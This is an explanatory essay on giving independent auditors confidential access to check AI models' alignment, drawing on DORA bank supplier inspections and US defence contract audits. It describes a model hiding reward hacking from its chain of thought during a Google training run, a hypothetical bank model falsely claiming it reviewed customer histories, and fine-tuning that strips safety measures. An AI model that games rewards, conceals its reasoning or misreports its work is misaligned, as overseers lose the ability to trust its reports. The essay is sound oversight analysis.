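# Structured access for independent auditors of AI model alignment under commercial confidentiality

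## What auditors want to check and what developers keep secret

An alignment audit is an outside check on whether an AI model pursues the goals its makers gave it. Companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, make claims about this when they release a model, based largely on tests that their own staff designed, ran and wrote up. Much of the underlying evidence stays inside the company. Some of it is commercially valuable, some would be dangerous if misused, and some may only be embarrassing. Structured access lets outsiders examine confidential material under rules on who sees what, where, for how long, and what information they may take away. Bank supervisors and defence auditors already work this way, and some AI companies accepted similar arrangements in 2025 and 2026.

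Talking to a model does little to verify the claim that it does not covertly work against its developer, because an honest model and a deceptive one that recognises a test may well give the same answers. A sceptical outsider would want to see how the model behaves when it has a real opportunity to cheat and no sign that anyone is watching, and to read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which developers often hide from customers. They would also want to know whether training rewarded the model for concealing things, whether staff ran further tests that came out badly, and whether the tested model is the same one that customers and the company's own engineers now use.

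### Types of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adapts a classification from software testing to AI. Black-box access lets an auditor only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. For example, the auditor might give the model a programming task in which it could switch off a monitoring script, and see whether it does. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. With these, the auditor could notice that a model that left the script running had come close to switching it off.

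White-box access lets an auditor inspect all of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations (the intermediate values it computes while working on an input), and fine-tune the model, which means training it further. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. Transcripts without pandering show only that the model did not pander in those conversations. With white-box access, the auditor can train a simple classifier to guess from the activations whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If the classifier cannot do this reliably, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander. However, a classifier can also fail for other reasons, and Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are still imperfect.

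Outside-the-box access covers information about how a company made the model and how people use it, such as data, code, documentation and internal test results. An auditor with this access might learn from a training log that the company had penalised the model for admitting to shortcuts. This access is separate from access to the model itself, so someone who holds the complete weights but no training records still cannot tell whether the questions in a safety test appeared in the training data. Casper and colleagues describe an intermediate arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model through an interface but cannot copy its weights.

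In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues, who report this argument, call it unsubstantiated. Google arguably had a point about performance, such as accuracy on a medical exam. But no finite number of queries can establish that a model never behaves covertly without further assumptions. Researchers have since run experiments to test how much deeper forms of access help in practice.

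### Four kinds of material

An auditor who can compute with a model's weights can use gradients to search systematically for inputs that make the model misbehave. These inputs often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to think of them. The auditor can also alter the model's activations directly, which helps find backdoors and deception that ordinary text may never trigger. Fine-tuning the model can reveal abilities that earlier safety training had only suppressed.

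Someone who stole a model would gain the entire product without paying to train it. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures, so the thief could also remove the developer's safeguards. A law-abiding competitor could hardly sell a stolen model openly, but a criminal group or a hostile state would not need to.

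**Training data and records** include the datasets, the code and its settings, the rules for scoring the model's answers, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different moments in training. A case that Google itself disclosed shows their value for alignment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training acted on the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Google was studying reward hacking, where a model earns its training score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. Over the run, features of the solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more common, while talk of hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a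 comparable run without that pressure on the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant.

The training records suggest that the drop in confessions in the later model's reasoning was not progress, though an outsider who read only that reasoning might have thought it was. We can't tell from one small run how common the effect is in commercial models, but the run gives auditors a reason to check whether the scoring process could see the chain of thought. Auditors can also use checkpoints to find where in training a behaviour came from. In an informal research update, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team attributed most safety-relevant properties of Gemini to pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers), rather than to later stages such as reinforcement learning. An auditor who knew this would spend less time on the later stages,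 at least for Gemini models.

This material would show a competitor how to build a similar model. Casper and colleagues point out that finding the right settings for a single fine-tuning job can take weeks or months of testing. Datasets are just as sensitive. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, argued in a December 2025 lawsuit that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (Bloomberg Law, 2025).

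**Evaluations.** Auditors want to know how a developer produced a published test result: which version of the model it tested, how hard the testers tried to bring out bad behaviour, and how many variants they ran. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or reveals whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. Whether a claim such as "we found no sabotage" holds up depends on these details.

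A competitor would learn how a rival measures its models and perhaps how an unreleased one performs. Disclosure also makes the tests less useful, because once the questions circulate, developers can adjust a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. For the same reason, an auditor's own tests lose much of their value if the developer sees them beforehand, so both sides need to keep their tests secret.

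**Internal red-teaming** records document a company's deliberate attempts to make a model or a safeguard fail. They show how much testing lies behind a report that no failures were found, which could come from ten people trying for an afternoon or fifty people trying for a month. They also show what the company did about the failures it found and which it left open. A rival would learn mostly which defences are not worth building, but an attacker would gain far more, because some of the recorded methods may still work.

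### What counts as a trade secret

A company can label any document confidential, but information is a trade secret only if it meets certain legal conditions, which are nearly the same in the United States and the European Union. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gave owners the right to sue in federal court. The definition in the U.S. Code's *Title 18* covers all forms of business, scientific and technical information, provided that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets three similar requirements: people in the relevant circles do not generally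 know the information or have ready access to it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Weights, training code and unpublished datasets will usually qualify as trade secrets. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, says in its guide to trade secrets that "negative" information, such as a list of failed approaches, can also qualify because it saves a competitor from trying them. A test result that only makes the developer look bad has a weaker claim, at least under the American wording, which depends on what somebody else could gain from the information. Sweeping assertions may also fail in court. xAI sued to stop a Californian law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, and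 criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

A trade secret remains protected when a developer shows it to an auditor who owes a duty of confidence. According to WIPO's guide, information that a company shares with a partner under a confidentiality agreement is still secret, and such agreements count among the reasonable steps required for trade secret protection. But an owner who discloses a secret to people with no obligation to protect it loses the property right, as the U.S. Supreme Court said in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984).

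In that case, the pesticide maker Monsanto had given health and safety data to the federal regulator, and it objected when the regulator proposed to disclose the data and use them in assessing other firms' products. The Court held that Monsanto had no complaint about data it submitted after October 1978, when the statute already spelled out these uses. It treated data from the preceding six years differently because the government had explicitly promised at the time to keep trade secrets confidential. A company's rights over data it discloses therefore depend heavily on what the parties know and promise at the time of disclosure, which is a reason to write the rules of an audit before it begins.

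Under the U.S. Code, an auditor who receives a trade secret under a duty of secrecy and discloses it without consent has misappropriated it. If the breach is wilful and malicious, a court may add exemplary damages of up to twice the ordinary award. The European Union's directive also makes it unlawful to disclose a secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement. According to its preamble, an auditor acquires a secret lawfully where the law provides for the audit, but remains bound by any duty of confidentiality. The directive makes an exception for a person who reveals misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest.

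### Three risks that need different protections

The leak of a method, the theft of a model and the publication of something harmful hurt different parties and call for different responses, but objections to outside access often treat them as one danger.

Loss of trade secrets hurts the developer because a rival that learns a training method can catch up sooner. Contracts, limits on who in the audit team sees what, and the threat of a lawsuit all directly address this risk, because anyone who leaks a secret is likely to be identifiable and to have signed an agreement. Audits may also add less risk than it seems. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another and people take know-how with them.

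Theft of a model's weights can hurt everyone. A confidentiality agreement does not stop a thief, and paying damages does not undo the copying. The useful protections are physical and technical, such as keeping the model on the developer's own servers and bringing the auditor, or the auditor's program, to it. Even these need care, because Casper and colleagues think a ban on handing over weights is neither necessary nor sufficient. Sharing a small subset of the weights would probably do little harm, while other outputs, such as the weights multiplied by the activations that feed into them, might let someone reconstruct the weights.

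The risk of publishing dangerous details or personal data comes more from the audit report than from the audit itself. Publishing a working method for defeating a safeguard endangers the public, and publishing a private conversation endangers the user's privacy. An alignment audit may well need real conversations. The Google DeepMind team, for example, used 50,000 user prompts after removing names and other identifying details. The obvious remedy is redaction, the removal of confidential passages before publication, but this raises the question of who decides what to cut.

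A good reason for refusing to give auditors a copy of the weights does not justify withholding a training log that they would read in a locked room. Passages that are too dangerous to publish may also be safe for auditors to read.

### Why publishing more would not settle the matter

Publication has an advantage over confidential inspection because readers can check for themselves instead of trusting an auditor. A group of researchers and advocacy organisations supported the Californian law on similar grounds when xAI appealed after its defeat. They argued that nobody can meaningfully assess a generative model without basic information about its training data, which may contain undisclosed personal information or benchmark contamination (MLex, 2026, *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law*). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training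 data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the appeals court heard the case on November 18, 2026, and had published no decision ten days later.

Yet the law in dispute requires only high-level summaries. As Popular AI explains, a summary could show an illustrator where a dataset came from and when the company collected it, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. Nor would such a summary reveal whether training had rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning. If the developer published much more, it would permanently lose its trade secrets, attackers would get the red-teaming file, and the tests would stop working, as described above. Brundage and colleagues add that many of the relevant details take expert judgment to interpret, so most readers would learn little from the logs alone. They propose that independent experts examine the non-public material and publish conclusions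 that others can rely on, much as financial auditors do.

This means readers must trust the auditor instead of the developer, so they need a way to judge the auditor. At a minimum, as Casper and colleagues insist, an audit has to state what access the auditors had and which methods they used. "We found no evidence of covert sabotage" is a much stronger statement from an auditor who queried the model and read its training records than from one who could only query the model.

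## Inspection rights over banks' technology suppliers

Banks have had to check on secretive technology companies for longer than AI auditors have. A large bank may keep its customers' accounts on a cloud company's servers and send payments through software rented from another supplier. If that software fails on payday, wages do not arrive, and the supplier holds the logs needed to find out why. Supervisors license the bank but not the supplier, so if a bank could hand over its responsibilities along with the work, supervisors would lose oversight of part of its business.

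European Union law lets a bank outsource a function but keeps the bank fully responsible for it. The rule is part of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), which has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and payment companies since January 2025. Because a bank answers for its supplier's failures, DORA requires it to write the right to inspect the supplier into their contract.

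### What the contract must allow

Article 30 of DORA requires every contract for technology services to state where the supplier will process data and to oblige the supplier to cooperate fully with the bank's supervisors. The inspection rights are compulsory only when the service supports a "critical or important function". This is a function whose disruption would materially damage the bank's finances or the continuity of its services, or whose failure would materially impair its compliance with the law or the conditions of its licence. Payment processing would count, unlike a tool for booking meeting rooms.

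For critical or important functions, the bank must have a right to monitor the supplier's performance continuously. Paragraph 3(e) divides this right into four parts:

- **Access.** The bank, an outside auditor it appoints and its supervisor all have "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". They may also copy relevant documents on site if these are critical to the supplier's operations. No other contract or company policy may impede or limit these rights in practice.
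- **Alternative assurance.** The parties may agree on another level of assurance if an inspection would affect the rights of other clients.
- **Cooperation.** The supplier must cooperate fully during on-site inspections and audits.
- **Planning.** The contract must include an obligation to give details of the scope, procedures and frequency of inspections.

Without the ban on limiting access through other policies, a cloud company could sign the clause and then turn auditors away under a house rule barring visitors from its data centres.

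The provision on alternative assurance deals with shared systems. If an auditor wants to read the raw logs of a server that several banks use, the logs would expose the other banks' customers, so the parties might settle for a filtered extract or an independent report on the logs. The provision applies only if other clients would be harmed. It does not mention the supplier's own trade secrets, so a supplier cannot easily use it to withhold a document just because a competitor would want to read it. Its exact scope is unclear. In August 2023, someone asked the European supervisors whether contracts need the provision only where they restrict the auditor's access to protect other clients, but the EU's insurance and pensions authority, EIOPA, lists the question as rejected.

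Although the right to inspect is "unrestricted", the bank must decide in advance how often to audit and which areas to cover, according to the risk, under Article 28. Where the technology is complex, it must also verify that its auditors have the skills to understand it.

Suppliers of critical functions must also take part in the bank's threat-led penetration tests, which resemble red-teaming: a team imitates real attackers and tries to break into the bank's live systems. The testers must be certified or follow a formal code of conduct, and must carry insurance against misconduct and negligence. Contracts with outside testers must ensure that nothing they do with the results, from drafting a report to destroying the data, puts the bank at risk. An AI developer worried about outsiders holding a list of working attacks could ask for similar terms.

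DORA lets financial firms with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in annual turnover and assets agree to delegate their audit rights to an independent third party that the supplier appoints. For all other financial firms, an auditor chosen by the supplier cannot replace the firm's own right to inspect. AI developers that pick their own auditors and allow no other inspection are offering the public terms that DORA permits only for the smallest firms.

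### Suppliers that banks cannot easily leave

A bank can threaten to leave a supplier, and DORA requires contracts to allow termination if the supplier commits a significant breach or if supervisors can no longer supervise the bank effectively. But moving years of data to another cloud company is slow and expensive, which weakens the threat. The European Parliament and Council therefore added direct oversight by public authorities for the suppliers on which the financial system depends most.

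The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, decide which suppliers are critical. They consider how much damage a large failure would do, how important the supplier's customers are, how far those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. They published the first list on November 18, 2025, using the registers in which financial firms must record their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The law firm Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) summarises the list as 19 suppliers, including cloud, data centre and network companies and financial technology specialists. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*,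 but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

One of the three authorities becomes the Lead Overseer of each critical supplier. It can demand documents, examine records and data in any format, take certified copies and summon the supplier's representatives to explain them. Its inspectors can enter offices and data centres and seal rooms or records while they work. They must normally give reasonable notice, but not if a warning would defeat the purpose of the inspection. The supplier pays for this oversight through fees.

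A supplier that refuses to cooperate faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million in total. A company might be willing to pay that much to protect a serious secret.

The penalty does not apply to a supplier that only rejects the overseer's recommendations. A supplier has 60 days to accept them or explain why it will not. If the explanation is inadequate, the overseer publishes the supplier's name and the nature of the problem. The heaviest sanction, even against the largest suppliers, works through their customers. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend the service or end their contracts.

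The powers are also much weaker outside the EU. The overseer can inspect premises there only if the supplier consents and the country's authorities do not object. If either refuses, the overseer has to work with the documents it already has and record what it could not check. Banks may use a critical supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up a European subsidiary within 12 months of being designated critical, which gives the overseer a local office to contact. But an American AI developer's subsidiary might hold little more than sales contracts, while the training records and the people who understand them remain in California.

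### The American law and the newer European guidelines

In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets the federal agency that examines a bank also examine covered services that another company performs for the bank, as if the bank were performing them on its own premises. The agency does not need a clause in the contract, and nobody has to designate the supplier as critical first. The act gives the bank itself no right to audit, so the bank has to negotiate one. The covered services are clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and similar functions. A model that summarises account records probably fits this description, but a developer could dispute whether a model that negotiates with customers does.

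The European Banking Authority's (EBA) 2019 outsourcing guidelines covered both technology and other services. Their replacements, published on September 18, 2026, cover only services outside information and communications technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026). As of early October, the EBA had not set a date for them to take effect, but it planned to give firms two years to bring existing contracts for critical functions into compliance.

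A bank that rents an AI model directly will therefore look to DORA, but the guidelines may matter when one of the bank's suppliers uses the model. Suppose a bank hires a debt collection agency, and the agency has a chatbot call the bank's customers. The bank is buying debt collection, but a model does much of the collecting. Morrison Foerster explain that the new guidelines require the bank to record technology subcontractors that effectively underpin a critical service of this kind. The EBA's *Draft Consultation Paper on the Guidelines on Sound Management of Third-Party Risk* (2025) went further, requiring subcontractors for critical functions to give the bank and its supervisors the same rights of access, inspection and audit as the main supplier. It also repeated DORA's audit clause almost word for word, including the provision on other clients' rights.

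### How suppliers' secrets survive inspection

DORA imposes professional secrecy on everyone who works or has worked for the supervisors, including the auditors and experts they hire. People bound by this rule may share confidential information only where EU or national law allows it. The rule does not cover a bank's own auditor, so the supplier relies on a confidentiality agreement.

The overseer's findings also reach few people. It sends its recommendations to the supplier and to the national supervisors, who tell the affected banks about the risks. The public usually learns of a dispute only if the supplier ignores a recommendation without a good reason or incurs a penalty. This works for DORA because the warning reaches the banks that need to act. It would work less well for alignment audits, because developers make claims about their models to the public, who would have no findings to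 compare those claims with.

Pooled audits reduce the number of people who see confidential material. If a hundred banks each sent five auditors, five hundred people would learn a data centre's security arrangements, while a joint team might need twenty. In draft guidance on cloud services that predates the 2019 guidelines, the EBA suggested that banks without their own audit staff should consider audits "performed jointly with other clients of the same cloud service provider", according to Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service. The EBA reasoned that this would save work for the banks and the supplier. European financial companies jointly audit large cloud providers through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group. A shared audit concentrates on what the members have in common, so a bank that uses a service in an unusual way may still have to check that part itself.

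Certificates limit exposure further, because only the certifying body sees the evidence. A cloud company might hire an accounting firm to test its security controls once and then show the report to every customer. Out-Law explained that the 2019 guidelines let banks rely on such certificates and reports to some extent. Article 8 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* (2024) now sets the rule for technology services. A bank's contracts must give it the right to obtain information and carry out inspections, and over time the bank may not rely on certificates and supplied reports alone. It has to confirm that a certificate covers the systems and controls that matter to it, assess the content, and keep the right to conduct its own audit.

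These conditions would be hard to meet for alignment. A security auditor can test whether a company revokes the passwords of departing staff, and two competent auditors should reach the same answer. No test for whether a model would deceive its developer is as settled. An alignment certificate would therefore depend far more on the issuer's judgment, so a customer would have more reason to insist on seeing the evidence.

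### How suppliers have resisted, and how often banks inspect

According to Out-Law, cloud companies have argued that audits by every customer throughout the year would be unreasonable and expensive, and could create security risks. The EBA's 2019 guidelines kept the right to unrestricted access for critical functions, including physical inspections. Pooled audits and certificates address much of the objection to the number of audits, provided that the bank can still send its own people when these are not enough.

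Some of the resistance has come from the suppliers' customers. In October 2025 the European Association of Co-operative Banks (EACB, 2025) asked how far the EBA expected EACB members to impose standard audit clauses on all suppliers, including those outside Europe, citing the practical difficulty of negotiating them. A small cooperative bank has little to offer a global technology company in return for audit access. Another question to the European supervisors, published by EIOPA, called DORA's wording on unrestricted access "very troublesome".

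It is hard to tell how often banks use their inspection rights. Under DORA they must report to their supervisors every year on their new technology contracts, the types of supplier and the services they buy. They do not have to report how many audits they carried out or what those audits found. An unused right may still make a supplier more careful, but a contract that grants inspection rights is poor evidence that anyone has inspected the supplier.

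### A bank that runs on an AI model

Suppose a German bank uses a developer's model to sort alerts about possible money laundering. The model reads each flagged payment, looks up the customer's history, and either closes the alert or passes it to a human investigator. The bank accesses the model over the internet and pays for each use.

This is almost certainly a technology service under DORA, which defines the term as digital and data services that a supplier provides through its systems on an ongoing basis. If the bank had downloaded a model with open weights and run it on its own computers, there might be no ongoing service and no supplier to audit. Sorting the alerts is probably also a critical or important function, because a bank that fails to detect money laundering can breach the conditions of its licence. The contract must therefore include the full set of inspection rights, so DORA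 already gives banks a way to audit an AI developer.

The route depends on the contract, however. If the developer refuses the clause, the bank's remedy is to buy from someone else. If the bank rents the model through a cloud company, its contract may be with that company, with the developer as a subcontractor. The bank then has to assess whether the chain of suppliers prevents it from monitoring the service properly, and may need the cloud company to obtain audit rights on its behalf.

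It is less certain what the bank may ask to see. Article 30 grants access as part of the right to monitor the supplier's *performance*, and much of DORA concerns outages, cyberattacks and data safety. But DORA defines risk broadly, to include any reasonably identifiable circumstance in the use of technology systems that could compromise the bank's operations or services. That definition could cover a model that does its work dishonestly.

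Suppose an investigator rechecks some closed alerts and finds forty in which the model wrote that it had reviewed the customer's history but had not. The bank could demand the logs for those cases, the version of the model that handled them, and any tests in which the developer had seen similar behaviour. The developer could hardly argue that false reports of checks are unrelated to performance.

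The bank might then ask whether training had rewarded the model for concealing shortcuts, as happened in the small Google training run described earlier, arguing that the answer would help predict whether the fault will return. The developer could reply that its training records concern how it builds models in general, not the service it sells to this bank. DORA's wording could support either position. If the auditor also wanted to examine the model's weights, the developer would probably invoke the provision on alternative assurance, because theft of the weights could harm every other client.

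The bank cannot investigate other alignment questions. The model that sorts the bank's alerts may also help the developer's engineers write code, and an alignment auditor would want to know whether it sabotages their safety research. That question has no clear connection with sorting alerts in Germany, and neither do tests of an unreleased model that the bank does not use.

Banks could use the contract to widen somewhat what they can inspect. DORA requires contracts for critical services to set precise performance targets, which can be qualitative as well as numerical. A bank could limit how often the model reports checks it did not make. Evidence about false reports would then clearly bear on an agreed target, so the developer would find it harder to call it irrelevant.

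Direct oversight has a similar limit. The Lead Overseer examines security, availability, continuity and quality, along with the supplier's governance and testing. It can inspect all relevant systems and data that contribute to services for financial firms. If banks use Google's Gemini models through Google Cloud, Google Cloud's overseer has a good argument for asking how Google tests the models for that purpose. It would need a much broader reading of its mandate to investigate whether the models behave deceptively in settings unrelated to finance.

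### Why an alignment auditor is in a weaker position

A bank can inspect its technology supplier because it pays the supplier and because the law forbids it to buy critical services without inspection rights. The law gives even a small bank leverage, since a supplier that refuses to grant these rights loses every European bank that would have used it for critical work. An alignment auditor usually buys little or nothing from the developer, and no regulator is prepared to stop customers from using the model if the developer refuses the auditor access. The developer can also decline to invite the auditor back.

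A large customer could use its bargaining power to help an auditor gain access. DORA lets a bank appoint an outside auditor, and Article 30 does not prevent it from choosing a specialist in AI alignment. Several banks that use the same model could hire one together. But the specialist would work for the banks, which may want a narrower investigation than the public does. A bank that has rebuilt its operations around a model may also be reluctant to learn that it should stop using it. Its supervisor can press it to investigate more thoroughly, but only the risks to finance. Unless the contract allowed publication, only the banks and their supervisors would see the findings.

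## Audits of defence contractors' records

The Pentagon inspects its suppliers' records because it often agrees to pay whatever the work costs, whereas a bank inspects a supplier because it depends on the service. Nobody can say in advance what the first submarine of a new class will cost, so a shipyard asked for a fixed price might refuse, or add a large margin to cover the risk. Under a cost-type contract, the government reimburses the yard's costs and may add a fee. The yard then has some reason to charge for unrelated expenses, such as rents and dinners, and only the yard has the records that would show it. AI developers likewise hold most of the evidence for their claims about their models.

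Congress wrote a right to audit defence contracts into law in 1948, after a scandal. General Bennett Meyers, a senior official in aircraft procurement, apparently had a financial interest in a company that made aircraft parts. The company allegedly recorded his use of a Cadillac and a $10,000 redecoration of his apartment as business expenses, and charged for trips that nobody took. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the scandal in *United States of America v. Newport News Shipbuilding and Dry Dock Company* (1988), a ruling that limited what the auditors may see.

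### The audit clause

The government's audit rights are written into its contracts through a standard clause, *Audit and Records-Negotiation* (2020). This is clause 52.215-2 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing. It defines records as books, documents, accounting procedures and practices, and other data in any form. The type of contract determines which records the auditors may see.

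| When the right applies | Who may examine | What they may examine |
|---|---|---|
| The price depends on the contractor's costs or hours | The contracting officer or a representative | All records needed to show the costs claimed or expected, and the plants where the work happens |
| The contractor had to certify its cost or pricing data | The same | All records related to the proposal, the negotiations, the pricing or the performance of the contract |
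| The contractor must file cost, funding or performance reports | The same | The material behind the reports, to judge the data and the procedures that produced them |
| Any contract with the standard clause | The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office | Directly pertinent records of transactions under the contract; current employees, by interview |

The right to check reports would suit alignment audits well because it lets auditors assess both whether a contractor's procedures can produce reliable figures and whether a particular figure is right. With this right, an alignment auditor could examine how a developer counts cases of sabotage as well as the published count.

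The contractor must keep the records available at its office for three years after the final payment, and auditors may copy them. If there is a lawsuit or a dispute over a claim, the contractor must keep them available until the matter is resolved. It must also put the same clause into subcontracts above a certain value if their price depends on costs or if they require certified data or reports. A shipyard therefore cannot hide an inflated bill from auditors by having such a subcontractor send it.

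The Comptroller General cannot make a contractor create or keep a record that it would not otherwise keep in the ordinary course of business or under another law. This limit appears only in the clause's paragraph on the Comptroller General. Where the price depends on costs, the clause requires the contractor to keep enough records to support what it claims. An AI audit agreement that covered only the records a developer happens to keep would let the developer avoid questions about a training run by not logging it.

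The government is now rewriting the whole regulation to remove provisions that are neither required by statute nor essential to sound purchasing. In spring 2026 the codified clause still had its June 2020 wording, but since March 16, 2026, Pentagon contracting officers have used a rewritten version of Part 15, the part that calls for the clause, under the Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026). Contractors who propose labour and overhead rates under the new rules must still grant a right to examine the supporting records. The clause's number may also change, as *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) reports that officials are considering renumbering every clause to begin with 52.4. Neither change can abolish the main audit rights, because a statute, *Examination of records of contractor* (10 U.S.C. 3841), also grants them.

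### The agency that does the auditing

The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA), which the Pentagon set up in 1965, carries out most of these audits. It oversees about 9,000 contractors and keeps permanent offices at companies with enough work to justify them. In fiscal year 2025, the agency examined $788.4 billion in contract costs and issued 2,480 audit reports, according to DCAA's *Management Discussion and Analysis*. It put the savings at $5.3 billion, or about $7.60 for every dollar it spent.

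Reynolds's *DCAA Annual Report to Congress* lists $18.8 billion of "audit exceptions" separately from the $5.3 billion saved. Auditors raise an exception when they object to a cost, and the government may still pay part of it. DCAA's web page nevertheless labels the $18.8 billion as net savings.

If a contractor withholds records, the agency's director can issue a subpoena, which a federal court can enforce. The director cannot delegate this power to the auditors on site. The subpoena covers only records that the auditors have a right to examine, so a company can contest it by arguing that they were never entitled to the document.

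Auditors using these powers would learn little about an AI model that the Pentagon rents at a fixed price. The broadest audit rights do not apply if the price does not depend on the developer's costs and the developer did not have to certify any cost data. Even under a cost-type contract, auditors would mainly check whether the developer had spent what it claimed on computing time, and would have no obvious reason to ask what the model learned during that time.

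### Protection for what the auditors read

A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime under 18 U.S.C. 1905. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the employee loses the job. The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information, so a rival cannot obtain a shipyard's accounts by requesting the auditors' files.

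The Government Accountability Office reports that private accountants have also carried out some of the Defense Contract Audit Agency's cost audits since fiscal year 2020. The U.S. Code sets terms for these accountants that an AI developer could copy almost unchanged. They must be free of conflicts of interest, sign a non-disclosure agreement where appropriate, use the data only for the purposes in their contract, and never use them to compete for other work. If they break the terms on confidential data, both the government and the contractor whose data they misused can take them to court.

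None of these conditions stops an accountant from later taking a job with a competitor. That may matter little in shipbuilding, where last year's overhead rates soon lose their value, but it would matter more in AI, where an auditor could remember a training method.

### The shipyard's internal audits

The hardest dispute concerned documents in which a contractor criticised itself. Newport News Shipbuilding did about 98% of its work for the US government, and DCAA had a large staff at the yard. The company also employed nine internal auditors, who reviewed one department after another, checking time cards, invoices and vouchers, and told management what was wrong and what to change. An AI developer's internal red team has a similar job.

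In 1984, the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) began asking Newport News for its internal auditors' work. In October 1986 it subpoenaed their schedules, working papers, reports and time records, and the company's follow-up to their recommendations. Newport News refused to hand over the auditors' work product. A trial court sided with the company, and the Fourth Circuit agreed in January 1988.

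DCAA argued first that it should see the audits because the government was paying for nearly everything the yard did. The judges granted that this had "a certain common sense appeal", but found no basis for it in the statutes and no way to apply it to a company that did less government work. DCAA also argued that it needed to know whether the internal audit department was worth the money, since the government was paying for it through overhead charges. The court replied that the salaries of the yard's executives and lawyers were overhead too, and that verifying what a lawyer was paid did not require reading the lawyer's advice.

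Finally, DCAA argued that it could not check the company's accounting without seeing how the company had checked it. The court answered that DCAA could do its own analysis because it already had all the original cost data that the internal auditors used. The court read the law as giving access to objective facts about contract costs, such as invoices and time logs. The internal audits contained subjective judgments about how well departments worked and did not concern any particular contract.

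The same court decided a second case between the same parties in December 1988, and the company lost. DCAA had subpoenaed Newport News's federal tax returns and financial statements. The company argued that auditors could see only the data it had used to calculate its charges. The Fourth Circuit rejected this because a good auditor looks for independent evidence that the figures are accurate and complete. For example, if a contractor charged the government for a whole warehouse but sublet half of it, auditors might find no sign of the subtenant in the bill but should find the rent in the financial statements.

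Newport News also objected that the papers were commercially sensitive. The court observed that every auditor asks for information that the audited party considers confidential, and that DCAA does not pass it to the public or to competitors. Confidentiality alone therefore did not justify refusing to provide objective cost data.

Together, the rulings separate a company's facts from its opinions about them. Under the same distinction, an AI developer would give auditors the transcripts of attempted attacks but could withhold the memo in which its red team calls a safeguard useless. This distinction did little harm to DCAA, because its staff were on site and could repeat the analysis from the original records. An alignment auditor with three weeks and a few thousand transcripts could not repeat a year of red-teaming, so would lose far more without the memo.

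The first ruling also said that the government could demand even internal audits if a statute or contract specifically authorised it. Both sides appeared to agree that the Pentagon's Inspector General, who investigates fraud and waste, already had a broader subpoena power that covered these audits. An agreement between an AI developer and an auditor could likewise name red-team reports among the documents to be shared.

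### What contractors handed over

DCAA officials later acknowledged that the agency had not used its subpoena power to obtain internal audits since the 1988 rulings. Access came to depend on what each company would allow. GAO's *Defense Contract Audits* (2011) examined seven companies, including the five largest defence contractors. The seven companies had completed 1,125 internal audits in 2008 and 2009, and GAO judged 520 of them relevant to overseeing defence contracts.

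Six of the seven companies let DCAA see at least some reports. Four of them allowed auditors only to read the reports and take notes while company staff were present. Two of the six withheld the working papers behind the reports. The seventh refused all access, citing the first Newport News ruling. One company would not share audits of its computer controls because the details might help somebody break into its networks, which is also a common worry about red-teaming records.

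The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) asked for only about 115 of the 520 relevant internal reports. At one company, a DCAA team requested all the reports, including the 44 relevant ones. At the other six, auditors requested 71 out of 476, or about 15%. Five of the seven companies gave auditors lists with only brief titles, so the auditors could not easily tell which reports mattered. Companies also usually made them link each request to an audit of a particular contract or proposal. Auditors from three teams said the internal reports were not critical to their work and lacked useful detail.

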